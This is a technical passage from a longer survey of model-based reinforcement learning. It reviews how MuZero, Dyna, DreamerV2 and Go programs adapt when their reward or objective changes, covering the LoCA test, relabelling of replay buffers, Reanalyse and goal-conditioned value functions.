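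The results come from individual example episodes, without success rates. The objective was also easy for a planner without a terminal value, because every change in height immediately affects the reward. Zhou and colleagues warn that if a new task is very different from the training data, the proposals may be poor and the planner may need to search more.

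## What do tests on MuZero and its relatives show?

After a reward changes, MuZero adapts faster than an agent without a model but more slowly than a planner that makes full use of its model. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) lowered the reward at one of two goals and let MuZero experience the new reward there. MuZero still needed further training before it reliably went to the other goal, which was now better. Old values probably explain part of the delay. The model may also contribute, because MuZero trains it only to predict what mattered for the old task.

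### What MuZero's model learns to predict

MuZero trains its world model together with its value function and policy. It takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation as a hidden state, and runs the model forward through the next K recorded actions. At each step it makes three predictions, and training moves each one toward a target:

| Prediction | Training target |
|---|---|
| Reward | the reward the agent received at that step |
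| Policy | the share of simulations that each action got in the search at that step |
| Value | the rewards over the next n steps, plus the search's value estimate for the state after them |

MuZero's hidden state does not have to match any later observation. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested what the hidden state retains by training a separate network to reconstruct the screen from it, without letting that network influence MuZero. In the video game Chaser, the hidden state for the current step contained the character's precise position, but the state predicted for five steps later did not. A new reward that depends on exact position would therefore be hard to compute a few steps into a plan.

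### Equivalent for one reward and one policy

The idea that a model can safely ignore such details is called *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if an agent that computes values with it gets the right answers, even if the model is wrong about everything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define this through the Bellman update, which revises an estimate v of each state's value by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

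```
(T_π v)(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]   over the actions a that π takes and the states s′ that follow
```

A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if its updates match the real environment's for every policy and function in those sets. It is *properly* value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the real environment.

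Grimm and colleagues prove that planning in a model gives an optimal policy if the model is properly value equivalent for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). The guarantee can fail if even one of these policies is left out, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's loss limits the model's error for only one policy, the one that collects the data. In the eleven-square corridor, the agent chooses among three moves on each of nine squares, which gives 19,683 deterministic policies. An agent that always walked right would have trained its model on only one of them.

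The definition also depends on the reward r. Suppose the old policy collects the same return from two rooms. A model that doesn't distinguish the rooms can still be properly value equivalent for that policy. If the new objective puts a reward in one of the rooms, planning with the same model may send the agent to the other.

Grimm and colleagues describe a model of a four-room grid world that gave the correct value for every policy, even though it allowed diagonal moves that were impossible in the real grid. Its errors cancelled out under the original reward, but they might not under a different one.

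Another experiment tried to make MuZero's model more general by storing past policies and training the model to predict their values too. This produced a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games. But all the past policies had pursued the same reward, so the change would probably help more with unfamiliar behaviour than with a new objective.

### The LoCA test

Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) tests whether an agent changes its behaviour everywhere after a reward changes in one place. Van Seijen and colleagues based it on neuroscience experiments that detect planning in people and animals. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns a reward of 4 in the old task and 1 in the new one, while reaching T2 earns 2 in both. All other rewards are zero.

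The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains on the old task until it has stopped improving. From most places, the best policy is to go to T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode near T1, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the new reward but nothing from the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains on the new task with access to the whole environment. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause training, start the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and count how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

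An ideal planner would go to T2 from the beginning of phase 3, because it already has a model of the routes to both ends and has learned that T1 is now worth less. A planner that relied on a stale value function would go to T1. With γ = 0.97, the discount factor in van Seijen and colleagues' grid-world version, an agent twelve steps from both ends would still value the route to T1 at 2.86, based on the old reward, when its correct value is now 0.72. It would value the route to T2 at 1.43.

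The score, called the LoCA regret, adds up the agent's failures during phase 3:

```
regret = sum over evaluations of (1 − fraction of episodes that reach T2) × training steps between evaluations
```

An agent that fails every time for 2,000 training steps and then succeeds every time has a regret of 2,000. An ideal planner has a regret of 0.

In the grid world, a program that learned a table of transitions and rewards and then fully recalculated its values at every step had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 even when van Seijen and colleagues made its model learn ten times more slowly. When the program updated only the value of its current square at each step, its regret rose to 1,720. Q-learning, which has no model, had a regret of 39,520.

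In LoCA, the agent has to learn the new reward from experience. An operator who swaps the cost function at run time supplies the new reward directly, which removes one possible cause of failure. But LoCA is easier in another way, because the agent keeps training its value function and policy.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was the bottom of the valley, where the car had to be almost at rest. Near T1, every action pushed the car to the right, so it could not leave. MuZero trained for 200,000 steps on the old task, 5,000 near T1, and 40,000 on the new task.

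They varied K and the amount of root noise ε in the policy prior. The table gives the LoCA regret in thousands:

| Root noise ε | MuZero, K = 3 | MuZero, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of 7.30. MuZero's regret was lower at all these settings but never came close to 0. At noise levels of 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy.

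MuZero did carry over something useful from the old task. When it was first trained on a version of the task with scrambled controls, where it learned nothing it could reuse, its regret at K = 3 and ε = 0.2 was 15.21. Training on the old task reduced that regret by 85 percent. For Sarsa(λ), the reduction was 42 percent.

The effect of noise is consistent with a stale prior having limited the search. Mountain Car has three actions, so noise gives an action to which the old policy assigns almost no probability about 3 percent of the prior on average at ε = 0.1 and 7 percent at ε = 0.2. But noise also makes the agent's training experience more varied, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

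Doubling the simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference, perhaps partly because the task takes about 80 to 120 steps. A 50-simulation search reaches at most 50 steps ahead, and usually far fewer. From the middle of the environment it cannot reach either reward, so its choice depends on the learned values and the prior.

These results come from one small task and a third-party reimplementation of MuZero. MuZero also had trouble reaching T2, so van Seijen and colleagues started half of the training episodes in a smaller region around T2.

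The size of the regret is also hard to interpret. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that how fast an agent relearns in phase 3 also depends on exploration and other abilities unrelated to planning. In their view, the regret shows whether an agent adapted fully before phase 3, but not how close it came. Their revised test measures the agent's average return during phase 2 and only classifies the agent as adaptive or not.

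### How training preserves the old values

Wan and colleagues trace MuZero's difficulty partly to the way it stores its training targets. After each search, MuZero saves the search's value estimate in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. It later trains V on

```
target for V(s_t) = r_t + γ r_t+1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_t+n−1  +  γ^n × (stored estimate for s_t+n)
```

During phase 2, the agent visits only the area around T1. The stored estimates for all other states date from phase 1, when T1 was worth 4, and they do not change. Whenever MuZero trains on those states again, it moves their values toward the old estimates. Its policy should have the same problem, since the policy targets are also stored results of old searches.

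To solve this, MuZero would have to recompute the stored estimate with a new search, as a variant called Reanalyse does, in addition to replacing the stored rewards. Replacing only the rewards would not be enough because, if n is 10 and γ is 0.99, the stored estimate still has a weight of 90 percent.

Wan and colleagues derived this explanation from MuZero's algorithm. They did not test it by changing how MuZero stores its targets, but they did test the general idea in a grid world where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Two programs learned the same kind of one-step model and made one value update per step. One updated a square chosen at random from the whole grid, and the other updated only the square it was on. Both learned the old task equally well, but only the program that updated random squares switched to the best policy during phase 2.

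The model-based program that updated only its current square did worse in phase 2 than Sarsa(λ). It mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1.

The corridor agent got stuck in much the same way, between an old goal that no longer gave a reward and a new one it never approached. In the grid, squares near T1 had correct new values, but squares just outside that area still had high old ones. An agent that follows these values would approach T1 and then turn back. Correcting the values in only part of the environment can therefore lower the return.

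### Models that assume the old policy

A model's predictions can also depend on the old policy. Suppose a model predicts where the corridor agent will be after five steps, given only its first action. During training, the old policy chose the other four actions, and it always went right. From square 6, the model would predict that a first step left leads to square 9 and that a first step right leads to square 10, which the agent enters on its fourth step, ending the episode. The model has no prediction for five steps left, so changing the reward cannot make the planner choose that route.

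Van Seijen and colleagues tested such models in their grid world. The table gives regret in thousands, with and without the first two phases of training:

| Steps predicted at once | Regret without earlier training | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The one-step model does not depend on the old policy, because the agent specifies the only action the model needs. Its remaining regret probably comes from updating the value of only one square at a time. The five-step model learned the new task fastest from scratch, but training on the old task first did not help it. So a design that speeds up learning on a single task can make the agent harder to redirect.

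Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that a similar dependence on the old policy may explain MuZero's regret. MuZero's model takes every action as an input, so it depends on the old policy less directly, mainly through its training data and value targets.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly MuZero's model becomes unreliable as actions depart from the policy that trained it. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. From states the agents had visited, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, then compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the real total.

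In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the policy became more predictable and produced fewer examples of unlikely sequences.

He and colleagues also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in evaluating later policies. A redirected agent faces a similar problem, because its model has not been trained on the behaviour it now needs.

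To find out how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the learned value function with random play inside the model. They then ran the search with either the learned policy prior or a uniform prior.

| Task | Search with the learned prior | Search with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | better than the policy alone, given enough simulations | works to some degree, but much worse than with a perfect model |
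| Lunar Lander | better than the policy alone, given enough simulations | fails completely |
| Breakout | no better than the policy alone | fails completely |

The search used no learned values in this test, so errors in V cannot explain the failures. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found that the model's errors were smaller on simulated paths guided by the learned prior than on those guided by the uniform prior.

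A stale prior therefore harms the search by steering it toward old behaviour, but helps by keeping it where the model is accurate. Removing the prior exposes the search to the model's errors. Tamassia and Böhmer avoided this problem with AlphaZero because it plans with a perfect model.

Removing the policy prior is unsafe even when the model is perfect. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents the real simulator and replaced their search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in order and ignores the policy. The value function was the only learned part still in use, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, a search that tried each of the five moves once did much worse than following the policy without any search.

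Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function probably makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. A change of reward would add to these errors. Neither study changed the rewards, so the results show how fragile MuZero's search is away from familiar behaviour, but not how much worse the search gets under a new objective.

Their other results suggest that search contributes less to a trained agent's behaviour than one might expect. Agents that used search during training but followed only their policy afterward kept a median of 90 percent of the full agent's performance. Of the tasks they studied, search after training helped greatly only in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing upright. If most of an agent's skill is in its policy, giving the search a new reward changes only a small part of what produces the behaviour.

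Hamrick and colleagues tested one possible remedy, training the model to reconstruct observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

### Reward functions MuZero has never trained on

Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on new reward functions in Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on different ones, at first without further training. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had a similar network but did not plan.

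| Success rate | Trained on 10 tasks | Trained on 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, training tasks | 97.6% | 77.2% |
| MuZero, new tasks | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction, new tasks | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| Q-learning, new tasks | 6.8% | 10.8% |

Planning helped on new tasks, but MuZero still failed at most of them. Reconstructing images made little difference on these tasks, although it had improved MuZero's scores on new video game levels, where the goal stayed largely the same. A model that retains more information helps little if the agent's values, policy and reward predictions still come from other tasks.

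The test was harder than a case where an operator changes the objective, because nobody gave MuZero the new reward function. Anand and colleagues suggest that having to discover the reward may have been the main obstacle when the agents trained further on the new tasks. They also suspect that the model had too little varied data and relied too much on features that mattered in the training tasks. After 10 million more steps on the new tasks, MuZero's success rates rose to 94.1 and 76.7 percent.

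The agents did much better when the new task differed only in goal position. In a separate Meta-World test of this kind, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded almost every time after training on other goal positions.

### Go with a different komi

Go programs have had to deal with outdated value functions in real competition. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, called *komi*. Komi is usually 7.5 points under Chinese rules, 6.5 under Japanese rules and 0.5 in games where the weaker player starts with extra stones. Changing the komi changes which final positions count as wins, but not how moves affect the board. These programs have the rules built in, so they have no model error.

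*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that programs with value networks trained at 7.5 komi often played games at 6.5 as well. The mismatch rarely affects the result. Black won by half a point in only 0.78 percent of the games collected at 6.5 komi, and would have lost those games at 7.5. At 0.5 komi, 5.33 percent of results would have been different.

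But in a close game, the old value can be far off. For one position, Wu and colleagues' network estimated Black's chance of winning at 34 percent with a komi of 7.5, 42 percent with 6.5 and 68 percent with 0.5.

Such errors matter most when a player can choose between a safe, narrow win and a gamble. Suppose Black, playing at 6.5 komi, can either secure a lead of exactly 7 points or try a risky attack that wins by a large margin half the time and loses otherwise. The safe plan always wins, but a network trained at 7.5 komi scores it as a certain loss and gives the attack a higher value.

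This mismatch was a problem for the program DeepZenGo, which lost a 6.5-komi game to the leading professional Mi Yuting at the World Go Championship. DeepZenGo evaluated positions by averaging the output of its value network, which was trained with a komi of 7.5, with the results of many quick playouts, which could use any komi. After the loss, one of its developers proposed setting the playout komi to 5.5, so that the average would behave like 6.5 without retraining the network.

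The correction is only approximate. In the example above, the playouts would score the safe plan as 1 and the network would score it as 0. If the two scores count equally, the average is 0.5, the same as for the attack, so the program would rate the two plans equally instead of preferring the wrong one.

Training a separate network for each komi would take a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues needed about three weeks to generate 30 million training games on four graphics processors, and about two more weeks to train each network. They instead trained a single network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They played every training game to the end, counted the points, and labelled the result as a win or loss at each komi.

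This network also learned to predict who would own each point on the board. At 7.5 komi, a program using it won 67.6 percent of its games against the same program with an ordinary value network, so learning about other objectives did not weaken its play under the original one.

The new network also let the program change its objective during a game. When a player is far behind, every move gives almost no chance of winning, so win rates barely distinguish good moves from bad ones. With *dynamic komi*, the program evaluates positions as if the komi were different, so that the game looks closer to even.

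Wu and colleagues tested this in games where their program gave an older version of itself a head start of one to four stones. The table shows how often the program won:

| Head start | 41 outputs, fixed komi | 41 outputs, dynamic komi | One output, dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% | 10.4% |

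With a single-output network, changing the komi could affect only the playouts, because the network still evaluated every position at a komi of 7.5. That program did about as well as the 41-output program did with a fixed komi. Dynamic komi therefore seems to have helped most when the value network could evaluate positions at the new komi. The comparison is not exact, because the networks also differed in general strength and each percentage comes from 250 games, with a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points.

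Labelling the old policy's games for a new komi shows how they would have ended at that komi, not how well a player could do by aiming to win at it. The players in those games were trying to win at 7.5, so a player who was safely ahead had no reason to gain more points.

In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) note that relabelling would require the training program to learn to play for the best score, not just to win. Their program, SAI, instead returns to positions where one side was well ahead, changes the komi to make the game even, and plays on from there. The new games show how the program plays when it needs those extra points.

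SAI's network estimates two numbers for each position: Black's expected lead in points, α, and how certain the outcome is, β. Black's chance of winning at komi k is then

```
1 / (1 + exp(−β (α − k)))
```

If α is 8 and β is 1, Black's chance of winning is 62 percent at 7.5 komi, 82 percent at 6.5 and 99.9 percent at 0.5. The program can change its objective by changing k in the formula, without running the network again. Morandin and colleagues trained very strong players for a 7-by-7 board this way, and *SAI* (2019) applied the method to handicap games on a 9-by-9 board.

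In the 7-by-7 experiments, the network did not receive the komi as an input, so its policy proposed the same moves at every komi, and only their evaluation changed. That may be enough in Go, where many good moves are good at any komi, but a robot that has to walk in a new direction also needs a policy that proposes different actions.

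## Can the value function be retrained, or trained in advance, for the new objective?

If a programmer has kept an agent's old experience, they can often retrain its value function without collecting more, because only the stored rewards need correcting. But retraining takes time, and it teaches the agent little about situations missing from the records. The programmer can instead train one value function in advance for a range of objectives, as Wu and colleagues did for 41 values of komi in Go.

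### Relabelling, step by step

Relabelling turns the steps in an agent's replay buffer into training data for the new reward r′:

```
for each stored step:
    step.reward = r′(step.state, step.action)
delete stored returns, search results and other old targets

repeat until the values settle:
    draw some stored steps (s, a, reward, s_next)
    target = reward + γ × max over b of Q(s_next, b)
    move Q(s, a) toward target
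    move the policy at s toward the action with the highest Q
```

Each update to Q, called a *backup*, carries value from one state back to the state before it. Deleting the old targets, such as MuZero's stored search results, matters as much as correcting the rewards. Many programs also compute their targets with a delayed copy of the value network, which is stale too until it catches up with the retrained network.

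A robot with continuous motor commands has too many actions b to list, so TD-MPC uses the action its policy would take. The programmer therefore has to retrain the policy along with the critic. If only the critic were retrained, it would estimate how well the old policy does under r′, and the planner would score each plan as if the robot went back to walking forward beyond the horizon.

The programmer must be able to compute r′ from the data in the buffer. Recorded body speeds are enough to score sideways walking. If the buffer holds only camera images, someone may have to label a sample of them and train a predictor on the labels.

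The buffer must also cover the states that matter for the new objective. If the corridor agent has only walked right from square 6, none of its recorded steps enters square 0, so all the relabelled rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing about where to go. The world model could simulate the missing steps, but it is often least accurate where the old policy rarely went.

### Evaluating the old behaviour and finding the best behaviour

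The simplest way to use relabelled records is to add up the new rewards along each recorded trajectory. This measures only how well the old behaviour does under the new objective, and in the corridor that sum is 0 from every square.

Backups that take the best action at each step can do better because they combine parts of different records, which lets the agent learn a route it has never walked in full. Suppose the agent explored during training, so the buffer contains a step left from every square but no complete walk to square 0. The step from square 1 to square 0 now earns 1. The next round of backups gives the step from square 2 to square 1 a value of 0.9, the round after that gives the step from square 3 to square 2 a value of 0.81, and so on.

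A critic that evaluates the current policy can reach the same result if the policy keeps improving. It first learns that always walking right earns 0. The policy then changes only on square 1, where a step left earns 1 immediately. Once the critic has learned the new policy's values, the policy also changes on square 2. This continues one square per round, so the policy changes on square 9 in the ninth round.

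### How quickly the old values fade

A full *sweep* gives every state one exact backup. Each state's new value is the best sum of one step of new reward and γ times the old value of the next state. After k sweeps, the value is the best sum of k steps of new reward and γ^k times the old value of the final state. A planner with a horizon of k computes this same score, so each sweep has the same effect as lengthening the horizon by one step.

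The corridor agent on square 6 needed a horizon of 6 to turn left, but after three sweeps a horizon of 3 is enough. When the old reward was 10, the agent needed either a horizon of 27 or a horizon of 3 after 24 sweeps. The sweeps take far less computation. Each covers nine squares with three moves each, so 24 sweeps take 648 calculations, while there are about 7.6 trillion action sequences of length 27. The agent also runs the sweeps only once, whereas it would have to repeat the longer search at every decision.

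A method that looks m steps ahead before relying on the existing values shrinks their influence by a factor of γ^m per sweep. The table gives the number of sweeps that reduce it to 1 percent:

| Steps before old values enter, m | Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 459 |
| 5 | 9 | 92 |
| 10 | 5 | 46 |

A neural network matches its targets only approximately, so real training can take longer. But the agent may start behaving correctly well before the old values have faded. On square 6, with both rewards equal to 1, it does so after three sweeps, when the old values still retain 73 percent of their weight in the retrained value function.

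### Fresh searches on old states

Tree search can supply the improved targets. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) develops Reanalyse, which picks a stored state, runs a new search from it with the latest networks, and trains on the results. MuZero Unplugged, the paper's version of MuZero, learns this way from stored data alone. Reanalyse reuses the raw observations and actions but refreshes their training targets (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

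Reanalyse does not refresh the rewards, because the reward predictor trains on the recorded ones. After a change of objective, the programmer has to relabel the recorded rewards before running Reanalyse. Otherwise the new searches would still optimize for the old objective.

Even with the right rewards, the first searches use stale values at their leaves. If those leaves are ten steps ahead and γ is 0.99, the agent needs 46 sweeps, as the table shows. With a million stored states and 50 simulations per search, those sweeps take 2.3 billion simulations.

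For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the value function to predict the next five recorded rewards plus a delayed network's value for the state after them. In a test on 57 games, with 99.5 percent of the training targets computed from stored data, this gave a median score of 127 percent of human level. Training directly on the search's own value estimate instead gave 115 percent.

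After a change of objective, the search's estimate could be the better target, because the five recorded rewards come from the old policy's actions. If the agent walks right in every recorded trajectory in the corridor, five-step targets drive all the values to 0. A search from square 1 can still find the reward at square 0 if the model correctly predicts the result of stepping left. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge that recorded trajectories can bias the value targets when the agent's policy differs from the one that produced the trajectories.

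A stale policy prior can also keep the new searches from trying other actions. In the earlier two-action example, a 50-simulation search would visit only the old action, and training on that result would make the prior even more one-sided.

For robots with continuous actions, Schrittwieser and colleagues add the recorded action to those the search considers at its first step and give it a prior of 25 percent. With that prior, the search in the two-action example would try the needed action within ten simulations. But this works only if the needed action was recorded, and a buffer filled by the old policy may contain few examples of it.

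MuZero Unplugged shows that an agent can outperform the agent that produced its training data when the reward is unchanged. Its agent learned 46 Atari games from another agent's recordings and matched or beat that agent in 44 of them. But with only 40 recorded episodes of a cart swinging up a pole, its average score peaked at 594 and had fallen to 343 by the end of training because the networks overfitted the data. Making dozens of passes over a small relabelled buffer risks the same overfitting.

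*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) investigates whether MuZero Unplugged performs poorly with limited data coverage, random environments or small computing budgets. The paper replaces the tree search with a one-step prediction from the learned model. This method reached a score of 150 percent on the Atari benchmark in 1 hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged on the same hardware.

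### When the agent has to discover the new reward

Relabelling requires someone to supply r′. In LoCA, the agent has to discover that the reward at T1 has dropped from 4 to 1, below the 2 it can get at T2. In the grid world used by Wan and colleagues, a program could adapt by updating the values of random squares, but it failed when its model predicted two steps at once, which made the model depend on the old policy.

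An agent can also fail to adapt to a new objective without any stale values. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet, a sampling planner that has no value function and scores plans only by predicted rewards, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy and a critic on experience simulated by its world model. Both had to use camera images to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets. The learned reward predictor kept both from adapting.

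When the agents kept their old experience, the buffer still contained many steps that recorded T1's reward as 4, so the predictor kept overestimating it. DreamerV2 was still stuck at T1 even after much longer training with access to the whole environment. When the experimenters cleared the buffer at the switch, the agents learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to forget what they learned about situations that no longer appear in their training data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

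Relabelling avoids this dilemma. It changes every old 4 at T1 to a 1 and keeps the records of the rest of the environment, so the predictor does not train on false data and should not forget what it has learned. An agent that discovers the change by itself isn't told which of its records are out of date, so it can't simply relabel them.

Wan and colleagues built one agent that adapted, on the Mountain Car task. It was a version of Dyna, an older method that updates its values with steps simulated by a learned model. The agent used linear functions in which learning at one input changes the predictions for only a few others, so learning about T1 hardly disturbed its predictions elsewhere. It updated its values at states drawn from a buffer of those it had visited. The buffer stored no rewards, so it did not go out of date.

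This agent came close to the best possible return after the change, even when half of its actions had random effects. The buffer had to be large, because steps near T1 soon filled a small one and the agent stopped updating values elsewhere. A version with neural networks failed. With longer training near T1, its model eventually stopped predicting the reward at T2.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which steps the agent deletes from its replay buffer. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest step when it is full. Theirs drops the oldest step near the new one once enough steps are stored in that area, so new experience near T1 replaces old experience near T1 and leaves the rest alone. A network trained at the start on random movements estimates how many actions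 separate two states, and states separated by few actions count as near.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted on the arm task. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 steps, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on whole sequences, so for them the method blanks out an old reward but can keep the state transitions around it, which are still correct training data for the dynamics.

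The reward predictions in DreamerV2 show the difference:

| Buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (correct: 1) | Reward at T2 (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, large | about 2.5 | not forgotten |
| Ordinary, small | about 1 | forgotten |
| Local forgetting | about 1 | not forgotten |

The figure of 2.5 is halfway between the old reward and the new one, as if the network had averaged equal numbers of old and new examples. It would still make T1 look better than T2. With this kind of averaging, the prediction would fall below 2 only if more than two-thirds of the examples at T1 were new.

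Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only tasks where random movement reaches most of the relevant states. They also note that the arm needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better buffer, since the new reward has to affect the values of states much further away.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead describes an agent that groups states into regions by reward and keeps a separate list of records and a separate reward predictor for each region. When a reward looks unlike any the agent has seen before, the agent clears that region's list and retrains only that region's predictor. In tests on the same tasks, it adapted much faster than an agent with the local-forgetting buffer.

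The regions reflect the old objective. In every run, the agent found three: T1, T2 and everywhere else. If a new goal appeared in the third region, the agent would clear its list for nearly the whole environment, although most of those records would still be correct.

### Recomputing values in under a second

An agent can recompute all its values almost immediately if its world is small enough to put in a table. Zhu, Li and Elhoseiny (2022), in *Value Memory Graph*, convert recorded experience into a graph. Each point stands for a group of similar states, and an arrow joins two points if a recorded step went from one to the other. The reward for following an arrow is based on the average reward of the recorded steps it represents.

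The program then performs value iteration, repeating full sweeps until the values settle. This takes less than one second because the graph is small and there is no value network to train. To act, the program finds a high-value point within reach, plans the shortest path to it, and uses a separate network to choose motor commands that lead toward a point along the way. That network learned which actions connect nearby states from the recordings, without using rewards.

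Zhu and colleagues tested a change of objective on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The original reward was for opening a microwave, moving a kettle, turning on a light and opening a sliding cabinet. The recordings also contained other actions that had earned nothing. They relabelled the recordings to reward only three of these, recalculated the values, and left all the neural networks unchanged.

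| Task | Success with old values | Success with recalculated values |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on bottom burner | 0.7% | 69.7% |
| Turn on top burner | 3.7% | 88.3% |
| Open hinged cabinet | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The objective was completely replaced, and recalculating the values was enough to redirect the robot to two of the three tasks. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the poor result with the cabinet. The recordings may have contained few good examples. The graph has arrows only for steps that someone recorded, so value iteration can combine parts of different recordings but cannot add a movement that is missing from all of them.

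Grouping states also limits which objectives the graph can represent. If a new reward distinguishes states in the same group, the graph averages them. Smaller groups preserve more detail but make the graph larger. The method also did less well on walking and running tasks, where success depends on precise motor commands. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network that chooses those commands, which only imitates the recordings.

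### Keep the old critic or start again?

Retraining can start from the old critic or from a new, untrained one. Repeated backups shrink the initial error. The old critic's initial error is D, the difference between the old and new values, while the initial error of a critic that starts at zero is the new value.

In the corridor, when the old and new rewards are both 1, every value is exact after eight sweeps starting from the old values and nine starting from zero. If the old reward was 10, starting from the old values takes 30 sweeps, because the high value at square 9 shrinks by only 10 percent per sweep. With the same old reward and γ = 0.99, it takes 238. Starting from zero still takes nine in both cases. An old critic is therefore a poor starting point when its values are on a much larger scale than the new reward.

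*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia et al., 2022) tests which parts of a DreamerV2 agent to keep for a new task. The agent first explored for up to 2 million video frames without a task, earning rewards for behaviour such as finding surprising situations. It then had 100,000 frames to learn one of 12 tasks with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. The paper repeats the comparison with several kinds of exploration reward.

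| Part kept from exploration | Effect on learning the new task |
|---|---|
| World model | largest improvement |
| Policy | small improvement on the walker, large on the four-legged robot, harmful on the arm |
| Critic | consistently worse than starting again |

Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the result for the critic to exploration rewards and task rewards differing in both scale and what they measure. They suggest that rescaling the old critic might help, but they did not try it and always discarded the critic in their final method.

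The old policy helped when the new task rewarded all movement, because it already moved the robot in varied ways. It hindered the arm, which earned a reward only near a target, because a policy that keeps moving the arm far from its starting position can miss the target altogether.

An old critic can be worth keeping when the new objective is closer to the old one. Csáji and Monostori's scheduler benefited from its obsolete values, although the resources had changed, not the objective. Fine-tuning a model trained on related tasks also helped TD-MPC2, but that experiment did not separate the critic's contribution from the world model's.

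Rajeswar and colleagues also gave some agents a predictor of the task reward before training them on the task. This made little difference with the walker and the four-legged robot, where agents could learn the reward quickly. It helped with the arm, where the agent otherwise had to find the target first. Without any training on the task, agents that planned with this predictor did better than agents trained from scratch for 100,000 frames. Training on the task still improved them considerably, partly because it corrected the world model.

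### Training one value function for many objectives

Retraining is too slow for a robot whose target changes several times a second. The programmer can instead give the value function a description of the objective, g, as an extra input, and train V(s, g) for many values of g in advance. When the objective changes, the planner supplies the new g, and the terminal value changes with it.

Morita and colleagues trained their balancing robot's value function this way. At the start of each ten-second training episode, the program drew a target speed between 0 and 1 metre per second and a turning rate between −1.2 and 1.2 radians per second. On hills, it also drew a slope between −25 and 25 degrees. The planner then controlled the robot with that g, and its plans provided the training targets:

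```
target for V(s, g) = lowest achievable [ cost over H steps under g  +  γ^H V(s_H, g) ]
```

This is the same kind of backup as in relabelling, with m equal to H. Training took only 150 episodes.

On sloping ground, the robot did about as well planning 46 steps ahead with the learned value as it did planning 80 steps ahead without one. The longest calculation for the shorter plans on the slope took 8.7 milliseconds, within the 10 milliseconds the controller has to issue each command. In a separate comparison on a hill, a long-horizon planner without a terminal value controlled the robot well but could not finish its calculations in time.

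These tests, all in simulation, show that the value function can handle combinations between its training examples. None of them used a target outside the trained range. The learning tests used speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second and slopes up to 20 degrees, and the hill comparison used a speed of 1 metre per second.

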